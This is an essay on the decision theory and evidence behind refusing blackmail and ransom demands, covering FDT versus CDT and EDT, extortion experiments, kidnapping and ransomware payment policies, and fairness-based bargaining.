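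*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) expresses evidential, causal and functional decision theory (EDT, CDT and FDT) as three versions of one formula. If V is the payoff, an EDT agent maximises E(V | act = a), the expected payoff given that the act is a. A CDT agent maximises E(V | do(act = a)), where "do" means setting the act directly and changing only what it causes. An FDT agent maximises E(V | do(output = a)), which sets the output of the agent's decision procedure instead.

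A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how CDT, EDT and FDT differ. A woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because she can't affect her twin's choice and defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons identically, so each gets $1,000. EDT agents cooperate, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin has cooperated too. FDT agents also cooperate, because the same reasoning produces both choices and each gets more if it leads them both to cooperate.

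FDT grew out of the updateless decision theory (UDT) that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls it a generalisation of Dai's theory. Before she has observed anything, a UDT agent picks the policy that looks best, meaning a full list of what to do in each situation she might meet, and she follows it whatever she observes. In the two blackmail problems below, FDT and UDT agents do the same thing.

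### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The program sends the target a letter. Should the target pay?

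The program binds her irrevocably, as Ellsberg advised, so the target can't hope that she is bluffing. But the plan would be terrible if she couldn't predict how her targets would respond. Exposure would cost her a thousand times what she demands, so by the formula above she would lose money if even one target in a thousand refused.

A CDT agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and her choice is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent pays for almost the same reason. Given that the letter has arrived, learning that she had paid would be better news than learning that she hadn't. The blackmailer can predict this, so she targets both. Both agents would have paid for the chance to bind themselves in advance to refuse.

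An FDT agent refuses to pay. She compares the results of each response her procedure could produce when given a blackmail letter. If it produces "pay", the blackmailer foresees the payment and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it produces "refuse", the blackmailer foresees the refusal and neither runs the program nor sends the letter, so the agent loses nothing.

Real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose this one runs the program on 0.09% of refusers because she wrongly expects them to pay. Out of 10,000 refusers, nine receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. If those 10,000 people were payers, she would target them all and they would lose $10 million. FDT agents therefore still refuse, including the nine who are holding a letter and know that the blackmailer has misjudged them. At an error rate of 0.11% the refusers would lose $11 million, and FDT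 agents pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake, since refusing would be far cheaper than paying at that rate.)

The break-even error rate is 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the harm, just like the critical risk. For an FDT agent, though, the relevant chance is not that a threat already made will be carried out, but that somebody threatens and punishes her even though she is a refuser. If the threatener also misses some of the payers, the condition for refusing is

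(chance of a threat if I refuse) × harm < (chance of a threat if I pay) × demand.

By this calculation, refusing Alice's $1,000 demand makes sense if she is more than ten times as likely to threaten people who would pay as people who would refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer must be more than a thousand times as likely to threaten those who would pay. How often FDT agents refuse blackmail depends on how well blackmailers pick their victims, not on a principle of refusing.

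### XOR Blackmail

The other well-known blackmail problem in this literature has a similar name but contains no threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things holds: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

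Paying does nothing about the termites, but an EDT agent pays anyway because, once the letter has arrived, her paying would mean that the house is sound and her refusing would mean that it is infested. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. A person who always pays loses $10,000 on average to termites. She also gets the letter and pays whenever her house is sound, which adds an average of $990. A person who always refuses loses only the $10,000. She gets the letter only when her house is infested, but the termites were there before the predictor wrote to her.

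CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent sees that her payment can't affect the termites. The FDT agent sees that her way of deciding affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house is infested. In Mechanical Blackmail, the harm does depend on the agent's way of deciding, because the program runs only if the blackmailer expects her to pay. The CDT agent ignores that dependence and pays, because the program is already running and her payment will stop it.

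Someone who wants to resist extortion could therefore go wrong by treating the blackmailer's choice of victim as fixed when it depends on the victim's policy, or by paying to change something that payment can't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of FDT that its followers avoid both mistakes.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Most academic decision theorists reject FDT, and blackmail is one of their reasons. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT agents refuse because people who refuse are less likely to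 face blackmail, but he asks how that could be relevant now, when "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT agents refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer is more than a million times as likely to threaten payers as refusers. They would pay the dollar to any ordinary blackmailer. So the disagreement concerns a victim who knows that the blackmailer threatened her by an extremely rare mistake. Schwarz's objection still stands for that victim, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

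William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* turns the same intuition into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you know for certain what each of your options will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. In his main example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right, and she would have left it out if she had predicted Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you will never meet another person or predictor. An FDT agent takes Left even though the bomb is visible.

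Abram Demski, who defends UDT, replied in the discussion of MacAskill's critique that a decision problem should come with an account of how people end up in it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across that whole process. Someone whose policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb pays $100 almost every time, while someone whose policy is to take Left pays nothing but dies in one case in a trillion trillion. By Demski's standard, taking Left is the better policy for anyone who values her life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

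MacAskill isn't convinced that we should judge a choice by possible worlds that the chooser knows she isn't in. He also worried that Demski's standard would make people ignore what they learn. For example, if you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, you might still have to order avocado because that was the better choice by your earlier beliefs. Demski answered that a policy can respond to evidence. Even by your earlier beliefs, "order whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "order avocado". Learning more fails to help only in cases like the bomb and the blackmail letter, where what you see depends on a prediction of how you would respond to it.

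Another reply is that the victim can't be sure she is the real one. If the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them, she may be the simulation, and her refusal would then stop the real letter from being sent. A commenter called dxu made a version of this argument against Schwarz, who answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person. The reply also works only if the blackmailer predicts people by simulation, and few blackmailers do.

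The best argument against Guaranteed Payoffs, I'd suggest to a sceptic, is a case with no blackmail in it.

 

Derek Parfit imagined a traveller dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival, and he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. Once she arrives, she will know exactly what each option brings and that keeping the money brings more, so if she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she won't pay. She therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents die this way, while FDT agents get the lift. Schelling's kidnapped prisoner has the same problem because he can't make his oath of silence binding. A disposition to do what one would have committed to beforehand helps people keep useful promises as well as refuse threats.

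Defenders of CDT can accept much of this. MacAskill suggests evaluating dispositions and acts separately by their effects. It can then be rational to acquire a disposition to refuse blackmail, even though acting on it is irrational once the blackmail has arrived. The 2026 essay takes the same view of a $100 demand.

The two camps disagree less about bargaining policy than the examples suggest. Both think an agent benefits from being known to refuse threats. They differ over an agent who has done nothing in advance to commit herself. A CDT agent who expects to reconsider when the letter comes will pay, and a good predictor knows it, so she needs something to hold her to her policy, such as a contract, a public pledge or a change in what she wants. An FDT agent needs none of these, provided the threatener can tell how she decides.

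Schwarz favours changing what people want. If a blackmail victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit, refusing is his best option, and he will refuse even if he follows CDT. In the button case, if Bob is sure that Alice will press the button, his pride would have to make submitting feel worse than losing $9,000. Pride is also less selective than FDT. An FDT agent pays when the threatener isn't good enough at telling refusers from payers, but a proud victim still refuses and takes the loss.

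### When the threatener isn't responding to you

Refusing a one-off threat helps only if the threatener's choice depends on the victim's. MacAskill argues that this dependence is rarer than the examples imply. A predictor who knows only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another could do better than chance without knowing how any particular person thinks. A blackmailer might similarly pick victims by their wealth or nationality. Deciding to refuse doesn't change Bob's wealth or nationality, so the blackmailer threatens him anyway. An FDT agent treats the link between his decision and the threat as a mere correlation and pays, as a CDT agent would.

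It is often unclear what an FDT agent should do when a predictor's method falls between a perfect simulation of her and a guess based on her nationality. She has to imagine her decision procedure producing a different output from the one it does produce, which is as logically impossible for a fixed mathematical procedure as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares think people handle such suppositions well enough in practice, but they describe working out what depends on what as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For example, if an experienced extorter sizes Bob up over the phone, it is unclear whether her hunch depends on his decision procedure or only on his tone of voice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* starts its defense of FDT by assuming that agent and predictor both depend on the agent's procedure.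 Critics could accept everything that follows from that assumption and still doubt that it holds for Bob and the extorter.

Some threateners could know Bob's policy and still ignore it. Alice might threaten everyone, or she might have committed herself to punishing refusers before she learned anything about him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner even when both sides can read each other's source code, because a victim who foresees an unshakeable threat may decide to give in. If Alice is equally likely to threaten Bob whether or not he would refuse, the condition for refusing is not met, and Bob gives in if he follows FDT.

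It doesn't help Bob much if Alice follows FDT herself. FDT agents cooperate with their twins only because it gets them more of what they want, though people sometimes take this as a sign that they will treat each other kindly. In the twin's game with a partner who will cooperate no matter what, an FDT agent defects, because she gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. An FDT extorter likewise has no objection to extortion. She threatens Bob if he would pay, and leaves him alone if he would refuse and she can tell that he would.

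The same goes for any promise she makes. Suppose Alice tells Bob that this demand will be her last. If he can tell whether she means it, and pays only if she does, she earns the $1,000 by keeping her word. If he can't tell but pays because he thinks it's worth a try, she gets the money whether or not she is honest, and she can come back for more. Bob's payment therefore has to depend on what she will do later, which requires him to understand her very well. She has every reason to convince him that she is trustworthy, even if she isn't.

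Bob has a similar problem making his refusal believable. All targets want extorters to think they never pay, including those who always do, so Alice learns little from Bob saying he won't pay. She needs evidence that someone who secretly pays couldn't easily produce, such as a record of refusing even when it hurt him or a law that forbids him to pay. Without such evidence, she can't tell Bob apart from many other targets, so whether she threatens him depends on how many of them refuse.

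## What experiments and ransom policies show about threats and refusal

A profit-seeking extorter should make fewer threats when more of her targets refuse, and she should not threaten anyone she can tell will refuse. Laboratory experiments and ransom policies give some evidence on whether people behave this way. Experimenters can control who is able to harm whom, but they work with small sums and volunteers. Kidnappings and hacks involve much higher stakes, but the criminals and their victims often hide what was paid.

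### The trucking game

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment on threats in bargaining in 1960. Two players ran trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and each had to get a truck to its destination. The short route included a one-lane road that only one truck could use at a time. A player could take a long, winding road instead, but according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, each trip that way lost the player 10 cents. The players did best by sharing the short road, for instance by taking turns to go first.

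The experimenters varied who could block the road. In one version, neither player had a gate. In another, only Acme had one, and closing it forced Bolt's truck to back up. In a third, both players had gates. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that players had the most trouble reaching agreement when both could threaten, and somewhat less when only one could. They maximised their payoffs only when neither could threaten.

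Giving Bolt a gate made things worse, which complicates the idea that a victim can protect himself by being able to retaliate. When Bob has a button, Alice loses more by carrying out her threat. One likely reason for the difference is that Bob uses his button only if Alice uses hers, whereas either trucker can close a gate first.

It's less clear that threats caused the losses. A player can use a gate to back up a demand, but also to block the road without warning, take revenge, or gain time while the two players work out who goes first. The experiment compares games with and without a means of doing harm, so the harm itself may explain the result. Later studies of threats in bargaining had mixed results. Threats led to worse outcomes in some studies, but in others players used them to signal what they were going to do, which helped them coordinate and earn more. Threats also worked as a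 deterrent in the 2025 experiment on anger, which varied who could send a message.

### Extortion without a spoken threat

A later group of experiments shows what happens when people repeatedly refuse an extorter, which the trucking game doesn't. These experiments use a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using such a strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the last round. With the right probabilities, the player can fix the relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

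Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested such strategies on people. In each round, each player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the other player nothing.

The strongest extortionate program followed these rules:

- It defected in the first round.
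- If the person defected in the last round, it defected.
- If both cooperated in the last round, it cooperated with a probability of 69%.
- If it defected and the person cooperated in the last round, it cooperated with a probability of 54%.

Over a long game, these rules produce the relationship

person's average − 10 = ⅓ × (program's average − 10).

A person who always defects earns 10 cents a round, and so does the program. If she always cooperates, she earns about 19 cents and the program about 37, gains of 9 and 27 cents. She faces much the same choice as someone offered a quarter of a sum of money, where refusing leaves both sides with nothing, although she never receives a demand.

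A milder extortionate program let the person gain two-thirds as much as it did, instead of one-third. Two generous programs started by cooperating, kept cooperating as long as the person did, and bore the larger share of any loss when she didn't.

The subjects were 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg, who played 60 rounds each. They didn't know how long the game would last, and nobody told them they were playing against a computer. The table gives average earnings per round in cents. The last column shows what the program would earn over a long game against a player who always cooperated, calculated from the program's probabilities.

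| Program | Students | Program earned | Student earned | Program's earnings if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 37 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 30 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 | 28.0 | 30 |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as they must in theory. But the programs' earnings ranked in the reverse of the order they would have had if everyone had cooperated. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds, compared with 34.2% for the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

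Students who refused lost money, but the program lost more. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost 1.1 cents a round, and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues think students refused mainly because they cared about fairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as well, so slow learning seems a weaker explanation for why they didn't maximise their earnings against extortion.

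I don't think we can conclude that the students recognised extortion and decided to resist it.

 

They cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the other player had cooperated, and in 22.0% of rounds after a defection. Someone who copies the other player's last move will cooperate steadily with a program that starts by cooperating and get stuck in mutual defection with one that starts by defecting. People who reciprocate out of habit can therefore punish an extorter without noticing the extortion.

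Later experiments found conditions under which extortion earns more than generosity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner’s dilemma*, also paired people with programs, but they let the game run long enough for people to learn and told them that their opponent was a computer. After learning, people cooperated about as often with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and the extortionate program earned more. More than half of the extortionate players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. A refuser who cares only about results should cooperate in this situation, because refusing a fixed program costs her money without changing its strategy. She has more reason to refuse an opponent she believes to be human, who might learn from her refusals.

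Unequal power helps extorters too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave some players more power than others and found that extortion brought the powerful ones a substantial net gain. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that a bonus for finishing ahead of the other player also kept extortion going. A refusal hurts an extorter less if he is partly playing to win, because he is still ahead after both have lost money.

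### Selten's kidnapper

In these experiments a refusal costs the victim a few cents. The game theorist Reinhard Selten, who later shared a Nobel prize with Nash, modelled a case in the 1970s where it can cost a life. A kidnapper demands a ransom D, and the hostage's family offers an amount C. Killing the hostage after a low offer brings the kidnapper no money, so the family has reason to doubt that he would do it. Selten got around this by assuming that the kidnapper might kill in anger, with a probability that grows as the offer falls further below the demand:

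chance of killing = a × (1 − C/D).

Here a is the chance that he kills if the family offers nothing. Let w be how much the family would lose by the hostage's death, measured in money, and q the chance that the police catch the kidnapper after a release and return the ransom. The family weighs the expected payment against the risk of a death, and it does best to pay in full as long as the demand is no higher than

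a/(1 + a) × w/(1 − q).

This is also the kidnapper's best demand. Suppose w is $1,000,000, a is 50%, and the police never catch anyone. He asks for about $333,000 and gets it. If he asks for $500,000, the family does better to offer $250,000 and accept a 25% risk of losing the hostage than to pay in full.

If capture is as bad for the kidnapper as losing x dollars, his average profit from making the best demand is

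a/(1 + a) × w − q × x.

With the same numbers and an x of $2,000,000, kidnapping stops being worthwhile when the police catch more than one kidnapper in six. In the model, a government can therefore deter kidnappers by catching more of them, punishing them more severely, or reducing what they expect to receive. A public promise never to pay reduces what a kidnapper expects only if he thought the money would come from the government. The family in the model deals with one kidnapper once, so it has no reason to refuse for the sake of other families.

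### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The United States adopted its policy of refusing concessions to terrorists almost by accident, when President Nixon's answer to a reporter became general policy. In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts that Nixon said at a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the broadcast and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official a few hours later.

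The best statistical case for refusing concessions comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. Their model treats the number of kidnappings each month as a random count around an average rate, and estimates when that rate changed. They found that winning concessions encouraged terrorists to carry out 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period 1978–2013.

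Countries in the three groups differed less in their behaviour than in their reputations. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even in the later period, kidnappers got something about one time in ten when they took Americans and less than one time in four when they took people from the paying countries. The median rate of kidnappings rose by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the paying countries after 2008, but these results aren't separate confirmations, because eight of the ten paying countries belonged to the European Union. The rates may also have risen for reasons other than ransom policy. During part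 of this period, Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were working in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

Jenkins, who had studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, is more sceptical. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, and he sees no clear pattern in them: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The United States and Britain had the clearest refusal policies, but the database lists more kidnappings for each of them (356 and 149) than for France (143) or Germany (108).

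New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. It counted 225 American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British hostages since 2001.

These totals are weak evidence against deterrence because they aren't adjusted for how many Americans or Germans were living and travelling in dangerous places. Kidnappers might take more Americans than Germans even if each American were at less risk. The totals also don't show how many Americans would have been kidnapped if the US government had paid ransoms, which is the number Brandt and colleagues try to estimate. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because refusal may have prevented some kidnappings even though Americans were still the most frequently kidnapped.

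### Why a refusal might not deter

Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Remote tribal groups and individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings and probably didn't know about the policy. Others had good reason not to believe it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. As the kidnappers released those hostages one by one, they seized more people to trade.

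Jenkins considers indifference the most important of the three. Unknown perpetrators, most of them apparently criminal gangs after cash, carried out 118 of the kidnappings. The American policy binds only the government and has never stopped families or employers from paying, so a gang holding an oil executive can ignore it. Terrorists may also want publicity, protection from bombing, or concessions from some other government, so refusing them money removes only one of their reasons to take hostages.

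Many kidnappers also take whoever is available, regardless of nationality, and in some countries gangs sell their captives to terrorist groups. These kidnappers are about as likely to seize an American whether or not the US government pays ransoms, so refusing to pay leaves the hostage worse off without having made her less likely to be kidnapped.

When kidnappers do notice that one target refuses to pay, they can turn to another. Argentina's government took a hard line with the urban guerrillas who carried out the country's first political kidnappings. This protected officials, but the guerrillas switched to company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The switch suggests that the government's refusal was credible and that the kidnappers could tell who would refuse.

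Brazil followed the opposite policy, freeing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador late that year. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits this judgment is uncertain. He puts most weight on whether the authorities catch kidnappers and break up their organisations. Brazil followed each release with mass arrests, and the guerrillas lost the wider struggle despite winning every negotiation. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, but kidnapping for money is uncommon because kidnappers usually go to prison.

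### What refusal costs the hostage

The policy has a clearer effect on people already taken hostage. According to a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins summarises, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. New America found that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had kidnapped 130 Westerners. More than three-quarters of them went free, but only two of the eight Americans did.

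If policy causes the whole difference in death rates, then by a rough calculation, refusing to pay saves hostages' lives only if paying would nearly quadruple the number of kidnappings. The highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues is an 87% increase. With that increase, kidnappers would take 187 people under a policy of paying for every 100 they take under a policy of refusal. About 22 of the 187 would die, compared with 47 of the 100.

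The assumption about death rates is probably too strong. Jihadist groups hate the United States and killed many of these hostages while at war with it. Still, Jenkins notes that jihadists view France similarly but release its citizens much more often. New America also linked a rise in deaths among French hostages to France's 2010 move towards refusing concessions.

The calculation also leaves out what the kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. If an extra million dollars lets a group kill a dozen people in its next attack, refusing could save lives overall. This is a good reason to refuse, but it is separate from deterrence because it would apply even to a kidnapper who ignored his victims' policies.

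### Freezing the family's money

In 1991, Italy tried to make refusal credible with a law that froze the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they couldn't raise a ransom. The law resembles Schelling's example of a house buyer who binds himself to a price, except that the state imposes the commitment on a family that may desperately want to pay.

In Selten's model, limiting the money a family can get hold of may deter a kidnapper, but it can also endanger the hostage. Suppose the family in the earlier example can get only $50,000. A kidnapper who knows this can't profitably ask for more, and he may decide that the ransom isn't worth the risk of prison. But a kidnapper who thinks the family has hidden money may still ask for $333,000. The family can offer only 15% of that, and the chance that he kills the hostage is then more than 42%.

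Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, similarly conclude that limits on families' ability to pay make kidnapping less frequent, but may also lead to more deaths or affect how long kidnappers hold their victims. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2014), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnappings and Their Duration*, analysed every ransom kidnapping in Sardinia from 1960 to 2010 and found that deterrence policies had mixed effects on the length of captivity.

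Jenkins is more sceptical than Vannini and colleagues, and says that bans on ransom payments in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. Ransom kidnapping did end in Italy, but it's hard to say how much the freeze contributed. Other explanations include changes in policing, political pressure on the authorities, and the growing appeal of the drug trade to the criminal groups responsible. If the drug trade drew those groups away, kidnapping would have declined even without the law, but it's also possible that the freeze pushed them into the drug trade, in which case the law protected rich families partly by moving organised crime into another business.

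The law avoided one weakness of the American policy because it applied to families, who were the people paying, and kidnappers could read about it in the newspapers. But kidnappers couldn't tell whether a particular family had money abroad or friends who would lend it some. A ban can also lead families to negotiate in secret, as Jenkins warns, and then kidnappers learn that some families still pay while the police learn less about the crime.

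Harsher punishment has a similar danger. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common after the penalties for kidnapping went up. The likely reason is that a kidnapper who already faced a very long sentence had less to lose by killing his hostage. When Italy later increased the penalties for murder, the death rate fell.

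### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware attackers lock an organisation's files, or steal them and threaten to publish them, and demand money to undo the damage. In January 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, began consulting on three measures against these attacks, which would be the first in British law aimed specifically at ransomware. The proposals were a ban on payments by public bodies and by operators of regulated critical infrastructure, a wider "payment prevention regime", and a duty to report attacks.

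The government published its response on 22 July 2025. It had received 273 submissions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Quinn reports 72% support for the ban in *UK Gov To Crack Down on Ransomware Payouts*, though people who answer consultations aren't a random sample of those a ban would affect. Respondents disagreed about exemptions and whether to include suppliers. According to another law firm, Pinsent Masons, the government's plans would still let businesses outside the ban pay, but they would have to notify the government first. Officials could then warn them if a payment might break sanctions law.

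The British ban was not yet final in February 2026. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026) described a targeted ban as the most likely outcome and a 72-hour deadline for first reports as still under consideration. The ban has no results yet, so for now we can judge it only by its design.

The legal ban on paying ransoms looks more credible than the American hostage policy. A hospital manager who would rather pay than cancel operations can abandon a policy, but a law with heavy enough penalties would deter her from paying. Attackers can also identify most of the victims it covers, since a council or a school is usually easy to recognize.

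British public bodies already rarely pay ransoms. Slaughter and May point out that the government had long held that they shouldn't use taxpayers' money for this. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told The London Weekly that many hackers might not have known this. If he is right, public bodies have suffered the consequences of refusing without getting much protection from it, and the ban may be most useful for telling hackers that they won't pay.

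Attackers may move to other targets, as Argentina's guerrillas did. Private companies could still pay after notifying the government, and so could a hospital's software supplier unless the ban extends to supply chains. Exemptions would create a similar problem inside the public sector, because letting hospitals pay when patients' lives are at risk would give attackers who want money a reason to endanger patients.

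A partial ban also can do little to make ransomware unprofitable in general. Leaving files locked costs an attacker almost nothing, so if an attack costs her $5,000 and the ransom is $500,000, she loses money only if more than 99% of victims refuse. The ban can still protect the organisations it covers if attackers choose their victims in advance, but it will protect them much less if attackers break into any vulnerable system they find and look up the owner afterwards.

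The planned reporting duty could help show which of these happens. A fall in the share of victims who pay wouldn't be enough to show that the ban works, because victims might be hiding payments or attackers might have switched targets. A useful evaluation would count attacks as well as payments, and compare organisations covered by the ban with similar ones outside it, before and after the law takes effect. If attacks on councils fell while attacks on private companies rose by the same number, the ban would have helped councils without reducing the total number of attacks.

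## Accepting unfair terms only some of the time

Flat refusal works badly between people who honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game over $10 rejects anything below $5, and the proposer sincerely believes that the responder's fair share is $4.99. If neither gives way, they both get nothing. The responder could avoid this by accepting every offer, but then anyone who knew her policy would offer her a cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have looked for a policy in between that would let the two trade without giving either a reason to exaggerate their fair share.

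### Settling for less than the frontier

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. Four rounds of mutual defection give payoffs of (8, 8), with yours first, and four rounds of mutual cooperation give (12, 12).

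Suppose you read the other player's code and find that it will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four, and will always defect otherwise. Accepting this deal would give payoffs of (9, 14), which is 1 more for you than refusing. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that you should refuse, because if you accepted, anyone who could read your code would offer you this deal instead of (12, 12).

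Yudkowsky assumes that some "magical" rule has already supplied the fair point, (12, 12). A rational agent should do worse than the fair point only if the other side does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than the no-deal point only if the other side does too. These conditions exclude (9, 14), but he noticed that they allow many deals between the fair point and no deal.

Those deals are useful when the other player has a different idea of fairness. Suppose it thinks (11, 13) is fair, and is as indignant about (12, 12) as you were about (9, 14). (The payoffs above can't quite produce (11, 13), so the numbers from here on are only illustrative.) If you accept (11, 13), the other player gains 1 from its skewed view, which gives other people a reason to adopt similar views. If you settle at (10, 11) instead, it gets 11, when it could have had 12 by agreeing with you. You still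 get 2 more than you would with no deal. The other player can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since you get less than the 11 it considers fair for you.

To find such a deal, each side can list possible outcomes, starting with its own fair point and getting worse for the other side at every step. Your list might be (12, 12), (11, 11.5), (10, 11), and the other player's (11, 13), (10.5, 12), (10, 11). The two lists meet at (10, 11). Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well before the no-deal point, so that a player with wildly skewed views gets no deal. He also warns against tailoring the list to the opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims.

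The steps must leave the other side worse off after counting its other opportunities. In Yudkowsky's example, you offer a buyer half as many paperclips at a lower, less fair price. This fails if he can get the same offer from another seller, because he then gets all the paperclips he wanted for less money.

Stopping short of the Pareto frontier wastes some of the gain, but this may be unavoidable. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) argued that if a bargaining system always picks outcomes on the frontier, then under a few other assumptions people can sometimes exploit it by lying about their preferences. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that an earlier proof of Armstrong's prompted his own solution, which he meant to stay as close to the frontier as stable incentives allow.

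### Giving each side what the other thinks is fair

Armstrong proposed a simpler solution in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Each side names a fair point and receives what the other side's fair point gives it. You think the other player should get 12, and it thinks you should get 11, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both of you than (10, 11). Armstrong believed this was the best possible result if neither side may get more than the other thinks it deserves.

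The other player gets 12 whatever it names for you, so it can name 11, 9 or 8 without losing anything. One commenter imagined "pirates", who choose the worst outcome for others whenever they are indifferent themselves. A pirate would leave you with 8, and so would someone who mildly disliked you. A player could also threaten to lower your payoff unless you raised its own. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the other player loses something by hurting you, and even a tiny penalty is enough to stop a pirate. The same commenter described the penalty as blackmail, but thought it worth giving in to because a player loses nothing by complying.

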